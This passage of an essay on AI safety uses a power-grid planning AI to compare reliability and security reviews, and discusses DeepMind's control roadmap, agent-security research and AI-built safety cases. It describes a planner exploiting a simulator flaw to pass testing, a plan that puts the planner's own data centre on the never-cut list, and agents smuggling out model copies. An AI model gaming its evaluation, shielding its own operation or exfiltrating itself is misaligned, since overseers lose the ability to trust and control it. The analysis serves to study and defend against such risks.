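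The last finding is that the plan's list of customers who must never lose power includes, between two hospitals, the data centre that runs the planner. This matters only to someone who takes hidden goals seriously. There may be an innocent reason, such as the planner having copied an old list. A reliability reviewer would probably let the entry pass because it makes blackouts no more likely, but a security reviewer would treat it as a defect and find out how it got there.

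Both reviews would support a firm cap, such as never letting the software raise a line's limit more than 10% above its old value. Engineers could prove that the program respects the cap for every possible sensor reading. That wouldn't prove 10% is safe for a line with overdue repairs, so the company would still need the better maintenance records. The reviews might conflict over remote access, which makes the grid more reliable by letting the software's supplier repair faults quickly, but also gives intruders another way in. The company would have to compare the harm from slower repairs with the harm from a break-in, using a threat model to decide which intruders to plan for.

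### What laboratories have said

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper also uses a power grid as an example. An AI doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it, and causes a power cut. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, because the AI didn't know it would do harm. They use "misalignment" for cases where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Because mistakes involve no adversary, the researchers expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work well, and they leave mistakes out of the paper's scope. For misalignment, they treat the AI as an adversary and take "significant inspiration from computer security", planning for it as a company might for an untrustworthy insider.

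Dividing risks by what the AI knows is sensible for many purposes, but it is a poor fit for the plan that exploited the simulator. The planner didn't know about the error, so by these definitions the result would be a mistake. Yet ordinary testing could easily miss it, because the search had selected the plan for doing well in the test. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly enough to include instinctive biases that a model has learned, which would cover many planners trained to exploit a reviewer. It wouldn't obviously cover a draft that scored best out of 10,000 by luck. They say that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and one of their remedies for mistakes, introducing a system in stages, would help here too.

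Like Arbital, DeepMind relies first on building an AI with no harmful aims and only then on security. Unlike Yudkowsky, it doesn't require that security to withstand an arbitrarily capable AI, because it assumes that abilities won't jump suddenly and that developers can correct their methods as they go. In 2019, Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, said his optimism depended on gradual progress. The paper leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work, so it doesn't claim to solve the problem that worries Yudkowsky most.

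The company's later plan, *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), explicitly adopts the "security mindset". It treats certain AI agents as untrusted and assumes that they are pursuing hostile aims, such as smuggling a copy of the model out of the company. The roadmap describes this as "assuming the worst in order to better stress test" the company's defences, much as cryptographers assume an eavesdropper. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself*, reported that the plan assumes some agents will go rogue, but the roadmap's wording gives a reason to design for rogue agents, not a prediction that they will appear. The roadmap also compares untrusted AI to employees who need privileged access to do their jobs, but adds that AI systems, unlike typical human insiders, could soon do a sizable share of a company's core work.

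Some security researchers go further and distrust the model by default. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the AI model in any agent as untrusted and enforce security in the system around it. The paper supports this with eleven real attacks on agents. The attacks are good evidence about outside attackers, who can turn even a well-meaning model against its owner, but they are weaker evidence on whether models develop hostile aims of their own.

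Anthropic says in its October report that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient, and that it sees a need to prove code free of bugs.

Laboratories also use AI for much of this defensive work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies a risk of circularity when a company uses AI to build and evaluate the systems meant to constrain AI. Where proofs can be used, they reduce this risk, because an independent checker can verify a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it. But if the same AI also writes the specification, someone else still has to read it and decide whether it describes what the company wants.
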